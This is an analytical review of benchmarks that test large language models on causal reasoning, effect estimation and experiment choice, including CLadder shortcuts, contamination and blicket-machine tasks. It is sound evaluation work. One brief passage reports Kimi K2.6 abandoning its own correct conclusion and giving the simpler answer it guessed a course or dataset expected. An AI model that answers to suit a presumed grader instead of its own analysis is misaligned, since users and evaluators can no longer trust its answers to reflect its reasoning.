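The story is absurd, but its question has a definite answer, which is no. An unobserved factor may influence both having a sister and cholesterol, so comparing patients with and without sisters would not isolate the effect. The assignment avoids this problem because, in the graph, it affects cholesterol only through having a sister. It lowers the share of patients with a sister by 40 percentage points and raises the share with low cholesterol by 5. Having a sister must therefore make low cholesterol less likely, by 5/40 or 12.5 percentage points on the usual formula.

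A model that had learned only that sisters have nothing to do with cholesterol would also have answered no to this question. Yu and Zhou use the question to illustrate reliance on familiar words. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered no with 99% confidence, but switched to yes when placeholders replaced some of the words.

CLadder's questions supply the graph and the numbers, so a good score would at most show that a model is skilled at calculation. Clarke and colleagues doubt that it shows even this.

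### Shortcuts in the generator

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions of ten types. Many of the questions about the average effect of a treatment describe the graph, give the probability of the outcome without the treatment and then with it, and ask whether the treatment will increase (or decrease) the outcome. Comparing the first two probabilities and checking the direction of the question gives the right answer almost every time, even when the question lists as many as seven probabilities. In the coffee-and-alarm question, for example, 66% is more than 42%, so the answer is yes.

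If nothing confounds the treatment and the outcome, comparing the two numbers is the correct calculation. But a model could apply the same rule everywhere and still score well. The rule fails in the first hospital, where treated patients recovered less often than untreated ones (58% against 72%) even though the treatment helps. It also fails on the sister question, where 76% is more than 71% but the right answer is no.

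The generator's code contains other regularities. In the "easy" set of published questions, each causal link has the same direction across all 37 stories that use real words, so a model can often get the answer from a single link. The "hard" set reverses the directions just as systematically. Questions about collider bias are even simpler. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and looking only at cases where it is present can make its causes correlate even though neither affects the other. The program doesn't use the numbers to set the answers to these questions. The answer is always no to "does X affect Y" and always yes to "does X not affect Y".

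To measure how well such patterns predict the answers, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities and the last, and whether certain phrases appeared. The classifier never received the causal graph in a form it could use. It got 87% right overall on questions it had not been trained on, better than GPT-5.5 did without written reasoning.

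| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Back-door adjustment (74 questions) | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
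| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that contamination is the most likely explanation for high scores. CLadder has been public since 2023, has spread to many repositories, and has appeared in more than 20 other evaluations. A model could have learned the generator's patterns from any of these sources, and testing it on new questions from the same generator would not remove that advantage. They also showed that models can learn the patterns quickly. Four open-weight models with little or no likely exposure scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 CLadder questions, all four passed 80%, and after 16,000, all four passed 94%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved about as fast as the one ten times its size.

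This makes contamination a serious possibility, but some scores for individual question types don't fit it well. The collider pattern is the easiest to learn, since the forest got every question right using little more than the word "not". GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% of these questions right with written reasoning, and GPT-5.2 got 59%. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should have done better, as should one that understood colliders. On the effect of treatment on those who received it, the shortcut worked 99% of the time, while three reasoning settings all scored between 88% and 89%, so those models were not simply applying it.

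The results on deterministic counterfactuals support the same conclusion. These questions give rules that always hold, then ask what would have happened in a particular case. The forest did no better than a coin toss on them, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94%. The forest's overall score of 87% therefore does not explain the models' success on the questions where the forest fails, though there may be a subtler pattern that a language model can learn and this forest cannot.

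Written reasoning added 13 points to GPT-5.5's score. Contamination would not obviously produce so large a gain, because a model should be able to use a memorised pattern without writing out its reasoning. A model that works through the arithmetic in writing would benefit from doing so. GPT-5.5 also scored 94.7% on the new questions, compared with 94.1% to 95.2% on the published ones, so it is unlikely to have been reciting answers to individual questions, though it could still have learned the patterns behind them.

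### Deleting parts of the question

If a model relies on the causal graph, removing the graph's description should lower its accuracy. Clarke and colleagues removed the background statement, the description of the graph, and then both. Accuracy in five frontier models fell by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Shortcuts would produce a small drop, but so would an ability to guess the missing graph. Most of the stories are familiar, and the remaining numbers are those needed for a particular formula, which strongly hints at the graph. A medical student given recovery rates split by severity, but not told how severity arose, would probably assume that it came before the treatment and get the first hospital right. The experiment shows that models can do without the stated graph on these questions, but not what they do when it conflicts with the graph they would have assumed, which is when tracking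 the cause matters.

The researchers also deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, and accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above the expected 50%. But 50% is too low a baseline when only one probability is deleted, because the other still helps in guessing the answer. If the question gives only the 66% chance of an alarm with coffee, the missing figure is more likely to be below 66% than above it, so "yes" is a sensible guess. If the two probabilities were drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 100%, guessing this way would be right three times in four.

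That argument does not apply when all the numbers are removed. But some questions can be answered without numbers, because collider questions have fixed answers and deterministic counterfactuals depend on rules. Together, these two types make up 14% of the set. If the averages include them, a model that got them all right and guessed the rest would score about 7 points above chance. The rest of the surplus probably comes from knowledge of how the stories usually turn out.

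Deleting a single word can sharply change GPT-5.2's accuracy on a question. The model answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but got it wrong almost every time after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working". Whether somebody is hard-working does not affect any calculation from the stated numbers. On a nearly identical question about other variables, the model was right in only 8% of attempts, and deleting any one of several unimportant words raised this to nearly 100%. Both questions were about the overall probability of an outcome. On such questions, GPT-5.2 scores 75% without written reasoning and 99% with it. The experiment appears to have been run without written reasoning. If so, it is strong evidence that immediate answers are fragile, but little evidence about answers given after written reasoning, the setting that produces the scores above 90%.

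### Two very different scores on CounterBench

A model that can reason about counterfactuals should do so on more than one benchmark. Clarke and colleagues therefore tested models on CounterBench, an independently produced set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, phrased much like those in CLadder. All the commercial models they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%, while the random forest scored 79.1%.

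*The Illusion of What If* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of open-ended questions, also reports CounterBench scores for six frontier models, and they are much higher than these. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 85.7%, and Qwen3-Max, the lowest of the six, 76.7%. The two papers differ by more than 30 points on the same model, so the low scores alone do not settle the matter against the models.

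Clarke and colleagues used a prompt that demanded a one-word answer, so most models wrote no reasoning, which might explain a low score. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which they also ran with reasoning at medium effort, scored 50.3% and 52.1%. With reasoning, the same two models had answered more than 93% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals correctly, and it would be strange for them to lose that ability completely on similar questions.

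It is also odd that GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and GPT-5.6 Sol score within the margin of error of each other, as do all the other models, when these two differ enormously on almost any other test. This suggests a shared cause in the experiment, such as the answer format, the way a program read the answers, or a mismatch between answers and labels. The labels can't be random, since the forest could not then have reached 79%. A count of the yes and no answers would help, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced set. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the near-chance scores are not good evidence that the models fail at counterfactuals.

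The forest's result is also evidence against the contamination argument. Its training on CLadder carried over to CounterBench, as did that of the open-weight models, which scored 59% to 72% on CounterBench after training on 4,000 CLadder questions. The two benchmarks must therefore share some surface patterns. If the commercial models owed their CLadder scores to these patterns, they should have beaten chance on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models seem not to use the features the forest uses.

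### Changing the names

Yu and Zhou replaced the names in CLadder's questions with placeholders and kept the structure the same. They drew 500 questions for each rung, all about familiar subjects, and tested five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters before and after the change.

| Rung | Average accuracy, original names | Change with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | +0.4 points |
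| Intervention | 61.8% | −7.6 points |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | −2.7 points |

Accuracy fell most, by almost 11 points, on questions about average treatment effects. By subject, it fell by 21 points on questions about vaccines and by 12 on questions about smoking, but rose by 9 on questions about water. Yu and Zhou infer that the models were relying on remembered associations, such as the one between smoking and cancer, which the placeholders hid.

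They argue that the association questions act as a control, because scores should have fallen on every rung if the placeholders merely made the text harder to read. But the models scored only 50.8% on that rung to begin with, which is about what guessing would give, so their scores had little room to fall.

The same problem affects their test on nonsense words. Switching to placeholders made no difference on average for the CLadder questions whose variables already have invented names. Yu and Zhou take this as proof that the loss of familiar words, not the clumsy grammar of the altered questions, caused the drop. But on the nonsense questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered no every time, Mistral-7B answered yes 92% of the time, and the other three models scored near chance. Clumsy grammar could not have lowered those scores, so the test cannot rule it out as a cause of the drop. The comparison does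 support the simpler conclusion that these models show little sign of calculating without familiar words.

The answer format is another limitation. Yu and Zhou took the answer from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word, so the models could not work through the question in writing first. A longer prompt that asked for the graph, the type of question and the adjustment produced no readable answer in 15% to 70% of cases. The researchers had capped these responses at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, which may have cut many of them off. With five solved examples, Qwen2.5-14B got 72% of the placeholder questions right, compared with 64% of the original questions without examples, so the model did not entirely lack the ability.

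Size alone did not help. The average accuracy of nine open-weight models with at least 70 billion parameters, which also had to answer in one word, fell 6.7 points on intervention questions, from 64.2% to 57.5%. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, fell 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its outputs were unusable. The effect of names seems to have disappeared for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. Clarke and colleagues found that it scored 94.1% on CLadder's nonsense questions and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense.

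The two studies are therefore about different shortcuts in different models. Associations between familiar words explain much of what smaller models do when they must answer immediately, but they can't explain GPT-5.5's scores, because the model does just as well when the words are meaningless or misleading. Patterns in the generator could still explain some of its scores, since using invented names doesn't remove those patterns.

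Yu and Zhou report much bigger drops for the large models on two other benchmarks, almost 30 points on CRASS and 18 on e-CARE, where placeholders replaced every noun. CRASS and e-CARE test everyday knowledge, such as what would have happened if a glass had fallen on a stone floor. Once the glass and the floor are X1 and X2, a careful human reader couldn't answer the question either. These drops confirm that the questions need knowledge about the world, as their designers intended.

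### Errors in passages and causal chains

METER, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 4,145 passages with three multiple-choice questions each: what caused an event, what would follow from some new action, and what would have happened if the past had been different. The researchers dropped any cause-and-effect pair that leading models could connect without reading the passage. GPT-5 correctly answered 93% of the questions about stated causes, 82% of those about actions and 72% of the counterfactual ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored within about a point of GPT-5 on each type.

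The wrong options were of four kinds, so the wrong answers show what kind of mistake a model made. On questions about causes, models most often chose statements that were true according to the passage but had nothing to do with the event. On the other two levels, they more often chose statements that departed from the passage. This second error is more worrying for someone asking about a particular patient, because the model answers from what usually happens instead of from that patient's record.

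However, the decline from one level to the next may have another source, the way the official answers were produced. The answers about stated causes came from existing human annotations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers on the two higher levels and people then checked them. What would have happened otherwise is often open to dispute, and a model loses the point if it picks a defensible option that isn't the official answer. In *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey of this kind of test, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) add that METER's passages come mostly from Wikipedia and news, and that multiple-choice formats may let models succeed through superficial shortcuts.

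The survey also describes errors unrelated to difficult calculations. Early GPT models tended to infer causation where there was none, perhaps because writers mark causes with phrases such as "led to" but seldom say that two events were unrelated. Qwen models instead often answered that a passage contained too little information when it contained enough.

A model can also choose the right answer and still get the causal chain wrong. *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) turned one set of questions about news events into several tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 99.8% of the original questions correctly but scored 59.5% when judging whether a proposed causal chain was valid. GPT-5 fell from 99.5% to 49.3%, while Grok 4 scored 76.8% on judging chains. Replacing a real name with an invented one tended to raise scores, in GPT-5.1's case from 70.8% to 74.5% across all tasks. Yu and Zhou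 found the opposite. *CausalityCheck* suggests that an unknown name makes a model rely on the text it is given.

The low scores on causal chains would count against the models if the labels were reliable, but the paper's opening example gives some reason to doubt them. In that example, people who work longer hours have less hair and perform better, and a model that attributes their performance to hair loss would expect shaving everyone's head to improve performance. The paper gives the correct chain as working hours to hair to performance, but on that chain, shaving heads would change performance. The conclusion is absurd because working hours are a common cause, affecting hair and performance separately. Language models generated the benchmark's chains and people checked them. If similar errors got through, a score near 50% could partly reflect wrong labels.

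Open-ended questions avoid fixed options, but someone has to grade the answers. *The Illusion of What If* collects 220 questions from sites such as xkcd's What If and Worldbuilding Stack Exchange. One language model breaks each response into a network of linked claims, then another scores it. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, while a response that only restated the question scored 6. The low score shows that empty text fails, but not whether a response full of well-connected but false claims would fail too, which is the harder case when trying to tell causal tracking from plausible text.

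### Building a sound test

Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the generator and everything it produces private. Withholding only the test questions is not enough, because 2,000 examples from the same source raised four models above 80%.

The content should be fictional, so that a model can't rely on what usually happens in hospitals. It must still be readable, so invented words that fit the grammar are better than placeholders in the middle of a phrase. The model's starting score also needs to be well above chance, or it will have no room to drop.

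The causal facts should then change while the text of the question stays almost the same. The two hospitals could serve as a template. Their recovery tables are identical, but the treatment helps in the first, where severity comes before treatment, and does harm in the second, where severity comes after. A model that always compares overall rates gets only the second hospital right, and one that always adjusts for severity gets only the first right. If a point requires both answers, each of these rules scores zero and random guessing scores 25%. Asking for the percentage instead of a yes or no would make lucky guesses even rarer.

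These pairs also allow a cleaner deletion experiment than the ones on CLadder. Without the sentence about when and how severity arose, the same text fits both hospitals, and the correct response is that the effect can't be determined. A confident answer would rely on a causal graph that the text doesn't supply. A yes-or-no format could not reveal whether a model detects this gap.

Every such test also needs a simple baseline model trained on the same kind of questions. Clarke and colleagues mention an earlier search for shortcuts that rated CLadder among the least vulnerable benchmarks, so a search that finds few shortcuts doesn't guarantee that a benchmark has few. Success on a second benchmark doesn't rule out shortcuts either. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on causal problems also improved on CLadder and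 three other sets of questions. That is encouraging, but the random forest's skill on CLadder also transferred to CounterBench, even though the forest had no causal graph. The trained model's gains would be stronger evidence of causal reasoning if they exceeded those of a forest trained on the same questions.

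## Estimating causal effects from data

Tests such as CLadder supply the causal graph, but an analyst working from patient records isn't given one and has to take two steps. The first, identification, is deciding which comparison in the data equals the causal effect. The second, estimation, is computing that comparison from a limited number of records and working out how uncertain the result is.

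In the first hospital, identification is the decision to adjust for severity. Estimation then gives an effect of 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 16. An analyst who doesn't adjust gets −14 points, with an interval from about −20 to −8. More records would narrow that interval but wouldn't remove the bias.

Researchers who cannot run an experiment commonly use one of four designs:

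- Adjustment for confounders works as it did for severity in the first hospital.
- An instrumental variable, such as a lottery for places on a course, changes who gets the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way.
- Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one, assuming that the two would otherwise have changed by the same amount.
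- Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won or barely lost an election.

An instrument usually reveals the effect on only some people. Suppose a hospital sends a reminder letter to randomly chosen patients. The letter raises the share who take a treatment from 20% to 60%, deters nobody from taking it, and raises the recovery rate by 4 percentage points. Dividing 4 by 0.4 gives an effect of 10 points, but only for the 40% of patients who took the treatment because of the letter. Economists call this a local average treatment effect. If the treatment would have no effect on everyone else, its average effect over all patients is 4 points.

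### Naming a design and filling in the details

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores identification and estimation separately. Its 174 questions come from three textbooks and 73 published papers, all in political science. GPT-5.3, with written reasoning and a Python environment, received each question with the data file and a description of the variables. It had to specify the design, the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and the exact quantity to estimate, then return an estimate with its standard error. It named the right design in 81% of cases but got the whole specification right in 38%.

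| Design | Questions | Right design | Whole specification right | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Adjustment for confounders | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |

One failure concerns a study of whether growing up with more sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles. The study used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument because it is close to random. GPT-5.3 identified the treatment and the outcome but missed the instrument and chose to adjust for confounders instead. Its comparison could therefore mix the effect of sisters with other differences between families.

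Some of the errors are less clearly causal. In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, the model chose the right design but labeled the effect at the cutoff a local average treatment effect, while the label in the reference answer is conditional average treatment effect. Many economists use the model's term, so this is mostly a difference in labels. Accepting the model's term would raise the share of correct specifications to at most 54%.

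Another 24 errors come from one textbook dataset on home visits to infants, which GPT-5.3 treated as a randomised trial. Sawarni and colleagues suggest that the word "assignment" in the question led to this mistake. The data come from the Infant Health and Development Program, which was a randomised trial, but a researcher later removed some of the treated children to create confounding. Another possibility is therefore that GPT-5.3 recognised the dataset and recalled the original trial. On the other 150 questions, GPT-5.3 named the right design 94% of the time.

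The model left out necessary controls in 42 of the 108 incorrect specifications, which was its most common error. For two questions about parliamentary gender quotas and health spending, it listed no controls, while the reference analysis adjusts for five earlier characteristics of each country. But the benchmark accepts only one specification per question, so some of the model's choices may be defensible.

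The estimates were better than the specifications. Half were within 13.5% of the reference value, and 83% fell inside the reference confidence interval. Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the details of research design are a bigger obstacle than computation. They are probably right, but the scoring exaggerates the difference, because one wrong detail fails a whole specification, while an estimate can be partly right. A good estimate also doesn't prove that the model identified the effect correctly. The median error was smallest on the adjustment questions, where the model named the design correctly least often. The controls may have made little difference there, or the code may have included them anyway.

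### Recalling published studies

A model trained on a paper could name the study's design from memory. *CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, provides a partial check by comparing results on published studies, textbook examples and newly simulated data. It scores the choice of method with F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100. GPT-5-mini, prompted directly, scored 61 on the published studies, 85 on the textbook examples and 89 on the simulated data.

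If the model had relied mostly on recall, it should have done better on famous textbook examples than on new data, but it did not. Acharya and colleagues attribute the lower score on published studies to messier data and more complex designs. The design may also be easier to recognize in a simulated story than in a real study, so the high score on new data does not guarantee that the model could identify a design without hints.

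Choosing the controls was hard here too. On published studies, OpenAI's o3 picked the right outcome 95% of the time and the right treatment 83% of the time, but the right controls only 52% of the time. Models often defaulted to ordinary regression, which gives the causal effect only if the included controls account for all the confounding. Asking GPT-5-mini to reason step by step, write programs or alternate between reasoning and actions did not improve its choice of method on published studies. It scored between 50 and 54 with these three approaches, below its score with a direct prompt.

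Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Causal Reasoning with Scientifically Validated Relationships*, asked models about published findings without giving them any data. They took causal claims from the abstracts of economics and finance papers and wrote 29,972 questions, such as whether a claim is true or whether one thing increases another. The best model, Qwen3-32B, got 61% right, and GPT-5 got 30%. Lee and colleagues interpret these results as showing a fundamental weakness in causal reasoning.

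Their answer key does not support such a strong conclusion. The correct answer to all 10,012 questions of the simplest type is "true". Someone who answered "true" to every claim and "increase" to every question about direction would score 80%, well above the best model's score. GPT-5 might have scored low because it tends not to endorse unfamiliar claims without evidence, or because the 2,000-token limit cut off its reasoning. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether models remember these findings, and none about whether they could estimate the effects from data.

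*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* recommends testing models on recent studies they cannot have seen. Simulated data also prevent models from recalling particular studies, and the researcher knows the true effect.

### Answers with and without code

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used simulated data to test ten models on common statistical traps. Its benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 75 datasets and 75 questions. One trap is Simpson's paradox, which reversed the comparison in the first hospital. Another is selection bias, a form of collider bias that can arise when data cover only hospital patients. The easiest questions name the confounder and ask about Simpson's paradox, while the hardest ask only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

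The models answered once from the raw data and once after writing a program and seeing its output. GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric, and its scores differed from those of three statistics students by 11% of the available points on average.

| Model | All questions, direct → code | Confounding and selection, direct → code | Hardest questions, direct → code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% → 43% | 41% → 62% | 18% → 33% |
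| GPT-4.1 | 25% → 37% | 17% → 47% | 8% → 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 14% → 8% | 17% → 5% | 4% → 3% |

Each dataset has more than 500 rows, so a model without code has to count hundreds of cases in the prompt. With code to do the counting, GPT-4.1's score on confounding and selection nearly tripled, so some of its failures without code must have been calculation errors. Mistral-7B did worse with code because its programs often failed to run.

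Code did not make up for missing hints, as o4-mini's score with code still fell from 57% on the easiest questions to 33% on the hardest. A program can calculate recovery rates within each age group, but the model must first identify age as the variable to split by. The rubric may overstate the drop somewhat, since it awards points for explaining a trap that the hardest questions never mention.

In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink and varied both its effect on health and its name, "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases, so neither the name nor the data changed its answer. The experiment is tiny and the models are old, but it shows that an analysis can appear to be based on the data when its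 conclusion comes from a label.

### New problems with known answers

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a new problem each time and tests more recent models as agents that can run code. A program draws a causal graph, a language model turns it into a story about a real subject, and checks compare the story with the graph. The program then simulates data from equations that the agent never sees. In many problems, the data contain noisy measurements of important variables and give the variables' exact values for only a few rows.

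Some questions can't be answered from the data, and the agent should say so. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and soil permeability, which nobody recorded, affects both irrigation and erosion. Using the subsidy as an instrument can at most identify the effect of irrigation on erosion in the fields where the subsidy changed the farmer's decision. The average effect over all fields remains unknown.

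The researchers ran twelve models three times on two exams. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, and their mix is based on existing real-world datasets. The hard exam has 200 tasks, with noisier measurements and more demanding causal structures. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score on the realistic exam. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, led the hard exam, mainly because its estimates were better under noise.

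The table gives pass rates on the hard exam for three structures. In a "front-door" problem, nobody recorded the common cause, but the treatment works entirely through a recorded intermediate step. An analyst can then combine the treatment's effect on that step with the step's effect on the outcome.

| Model | Recorded confounder | Instrument | Front-door |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 87% |
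| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 77% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 83% | 36% |
| GLM 5.3 | 100% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 30% | 61% |
| Average of all twelve | 95% | 65% | 41% |

The front-door column makes models look more likely to decline to answer than they are. Leban and colleagues count it as a failure in this column when a model wrongly declines to give a number, but when the model gives one, they grade the size of its error separately.

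The instrument and front-door columns are still worth comparing. Both kinds of story contain an unrecorded common cause, but the right response is to decline in these instrument problems and to answer in the front-door ones. A model that always declined, or always answered, when a common cause was unrecorded would pass only one of the two kinds. GPT-5.5 leans towards declining and Gemini 3.1 Pro towards answering. GPT-6 Astra does well on both, which neither rule can explain, and it could not have taken the answers from any particular study it has read. This is good evidence that its decisions follow the causal structure of the stories. The evidence for Claude Fable 5.1 is weaker, because it passed only 48% of the instrument problems on the realistic exam, against Astra's 95%.

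Most reasoning failures came after the models had interpreted the story correctly. When asked to draw the causal graph, they got it exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts, but they often misjudged which effects could be determined from the data. In 796 answers, a model wrongly claimed that the data determined an effect, and 502 of these involved an instrument. In its written reasoning, Kimi K2.6 concluded that a subsidy gives only a local effect, but then guessed that the question "likely comes from a course or dataset" that expects a simpler answer, and gave that answer.

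Some of these errors also depend on convention. In *CauSciBench*, one question is about the effect of education on earnings, and the reference answer uses living near a college as an instrument and reports a single number. Claude Opus 4.8 took a similar approach to the irrigation problem, assuming that the effects were linear, and failed. Economists often make such assumptions to get an answer, but nothing in the irrigation problem supported this one.

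The numerical work was difficult for the models even though they could run code. Across both exams, 52% of failures were inaccurate estimates, intervals or predictions, 43% were reasoning errors, and only 5% were failures to use the tools or submit an answer. The models' 95% confidence intervals for effects contained the true value 39% of the time. Coverage was 79% with clean data and 29% with the noisiest measurements.

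Leban and colleagues describe most of the missed intervals as centred near the truth but too narrow. Their definition of "near" is generous for small effects, because they divide the error by one plus the size of the true effect. In one front-door problem, the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 used the right method but estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". Under their definition, this counts as an acceptable estimate with a bad interval, although the estimate is only a seventh of the true effect. Noise in the measurements of the intermediate step hid most of the effect, and all eight leading models made much the same error on every run.

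## Choosing experiments and testing hypotheses

An experimenter can create comparisons that a finished dataset doesn't contain, but has to decide which are worth making. The most useful experiments are discriminating ones, where the rival hypotheses predict different results.

Suppose someone has the recovery table shared by the two hospitals described earlier, but doesn't know whether severity came before or after the treatment. Another 1,000 records from the same hospital would fit both possibilities as well as the first 1,000 did. But if the hospital assigns the treatment at random, treated patients will recover more often than untreated ones if severity came before the treatment, and less often if it came after. One trial of reasonable size is enough to show which is true.

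To choose an informative experiment, the experimenter must consider at least two hypotheses and work out what each predicts. A language model can write a sensible-sounding proposal without doing either, so researchers use problems where they can check whether the model chose informative tests.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

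Suppose a participant guesses that the numbers must go up by two. The triples 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 both get a yes, but neither answer shows whether the guess is right, because the guess and the true rule both allow these triples. Testing 1-2-3 would show that the guess is wrong, because the true rule allows it and the guess doesn't. A person who tries only triples that fit the guess can get a yes every time and grow more confident in a wrong rule. Psychologists call this habit confirmation bias.

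*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of Wason's participants were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 eventually found it. For every test that fit their current guess, the six had made 1.79 that did not, compared with 0.24 for participants whose first announcement was wrong.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases that fit the guess is not always a mistake. Suppose the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "up by two". Then 1-5-9 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes the guess. 9-5-1 violates the guess and would get a no under either rule. A case helps decide between two rules only if they give different answers for it. Wason's ratio is a good measure only when the true rule is broader than most first guesses, as it was in his experiment.

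Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to eight models, three of which ran both with and without written reasoning. Each model played 80 games of 45 turns, stating a guess and testing a new triple in every turn. Qwen3-8B without written reasoning found the rule in 6% of games, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 73%. All eight models mostly tested triples that fitted their current guess. The scoring was lenient, because one correct guess in any turn counted as success, even if the model later abandoned it.

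Prompts that psychologists had developed for people also helped the models. One tells the player to pick a property of the last triple and try its opposite. Another asks for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. These prompts raised the average success rate of models with written reasoning from 42% to 56%.

Confirmation bias explains only some of the failures, though. Written reasoning raised the success rate of all three Qwen3 models, from 33% to 41% for the largest, yet their tests became more one-sided. The largest model's ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Written reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses from the same answers.

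*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) replaces the numbers with words and the rules with categories of meaning. It also found that reasoning models did better than the others among the 12 models tested, but none came close to optimal play.

### Blicket machines

The rules in Wason's task only classify triples, but a similar task from developmental psychology has causal rules. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and the player has to find out which objects are blickets and which rule the machine follows. An either-or machine lights up for any single blicket, while an all-needed machine lights up only when every blicket is on it at once.

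With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two rules, so there are 32 hypotheses. An obvious first test is to put one object on the machine by itself. If the machine lights up, nine or ten hypotheses remain, depending on how one treats the case with no blickets. If it stays dark, 22 or 23 remain. An all-needed machine with two blickets never lights up for a single object, so the informative test is to put all four objects on and take one away. If the light goes out, the missing object was needed. Testing each object alone and then removing each from the full set takes eight tests and identifies every possible machine.

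*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the task into a text game in which models chose their own tests. The models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reliably identified machines that any one of the right objects could switch on. They often failed on machines that needed all of the right objects together, even when the evidence for that rule was as strong or stronger. The bias appeared across model families, sizes and prompting methods, and performance fell further as the number of objects grew.

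Adults have a similar bias, which young children seem to lack. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) cites a 2014 study in which children given enough evidence did equally well on both kinds of machine. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the models' inferences resembled those of adults rather than children, and suggest that the models learned the bias from text that adults wrote.

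They also found a remedy, in which a program asks the model for many different hypotheses, discards duplicates and treats the rest as equally likely. It then tells the model to choose tests that eliminate as many of them as possible. With enough hypotheses, the models did as well on all-needed machines as on either-or ones. Evidently they could eliminate hypotheses, but did not consider enough of them without help.

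*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with adults who could also choose their own tests. Each machine had four objects. The table counts the attempts in which the player got both the blickets and the rule right.

| Player | Either-or machine | All-needed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
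| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek chat model | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models fall short of the best human players on all-needed machines, but they define the best players as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. GPT-5 did better than the adults as a whole, with 92% correct compared with 67%. Its 24 attempts covered only six different machines, four times each, so the estimate is less precise than it would be with 24 different machines. On the all-needed machines, successful adults used 11.2 tests on average and GPT-5 used 10.4, both more than the eight that are always enough.

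Progress has been quick. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers in 2022 found GPT-3 and Google's PaLM could not work out a blicket machine's causal structure from observations. Many models show the either-or bias, but GPT-5's results suggest that it isn't built into systems that learn from text.

### Opening locks and carrying over what was learned

A person who has worked out one machine usually learns the next one faster. In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do too, using a virtual room with seven levers and a locked door. In each attempt, the player moves two levers and then tries the door. The player has 30 attempts to find all three combinations that work. In some rooms, one lever unlocks three others, any of which then opens the door. In other rooms, three levers each unlock the same fourth one.

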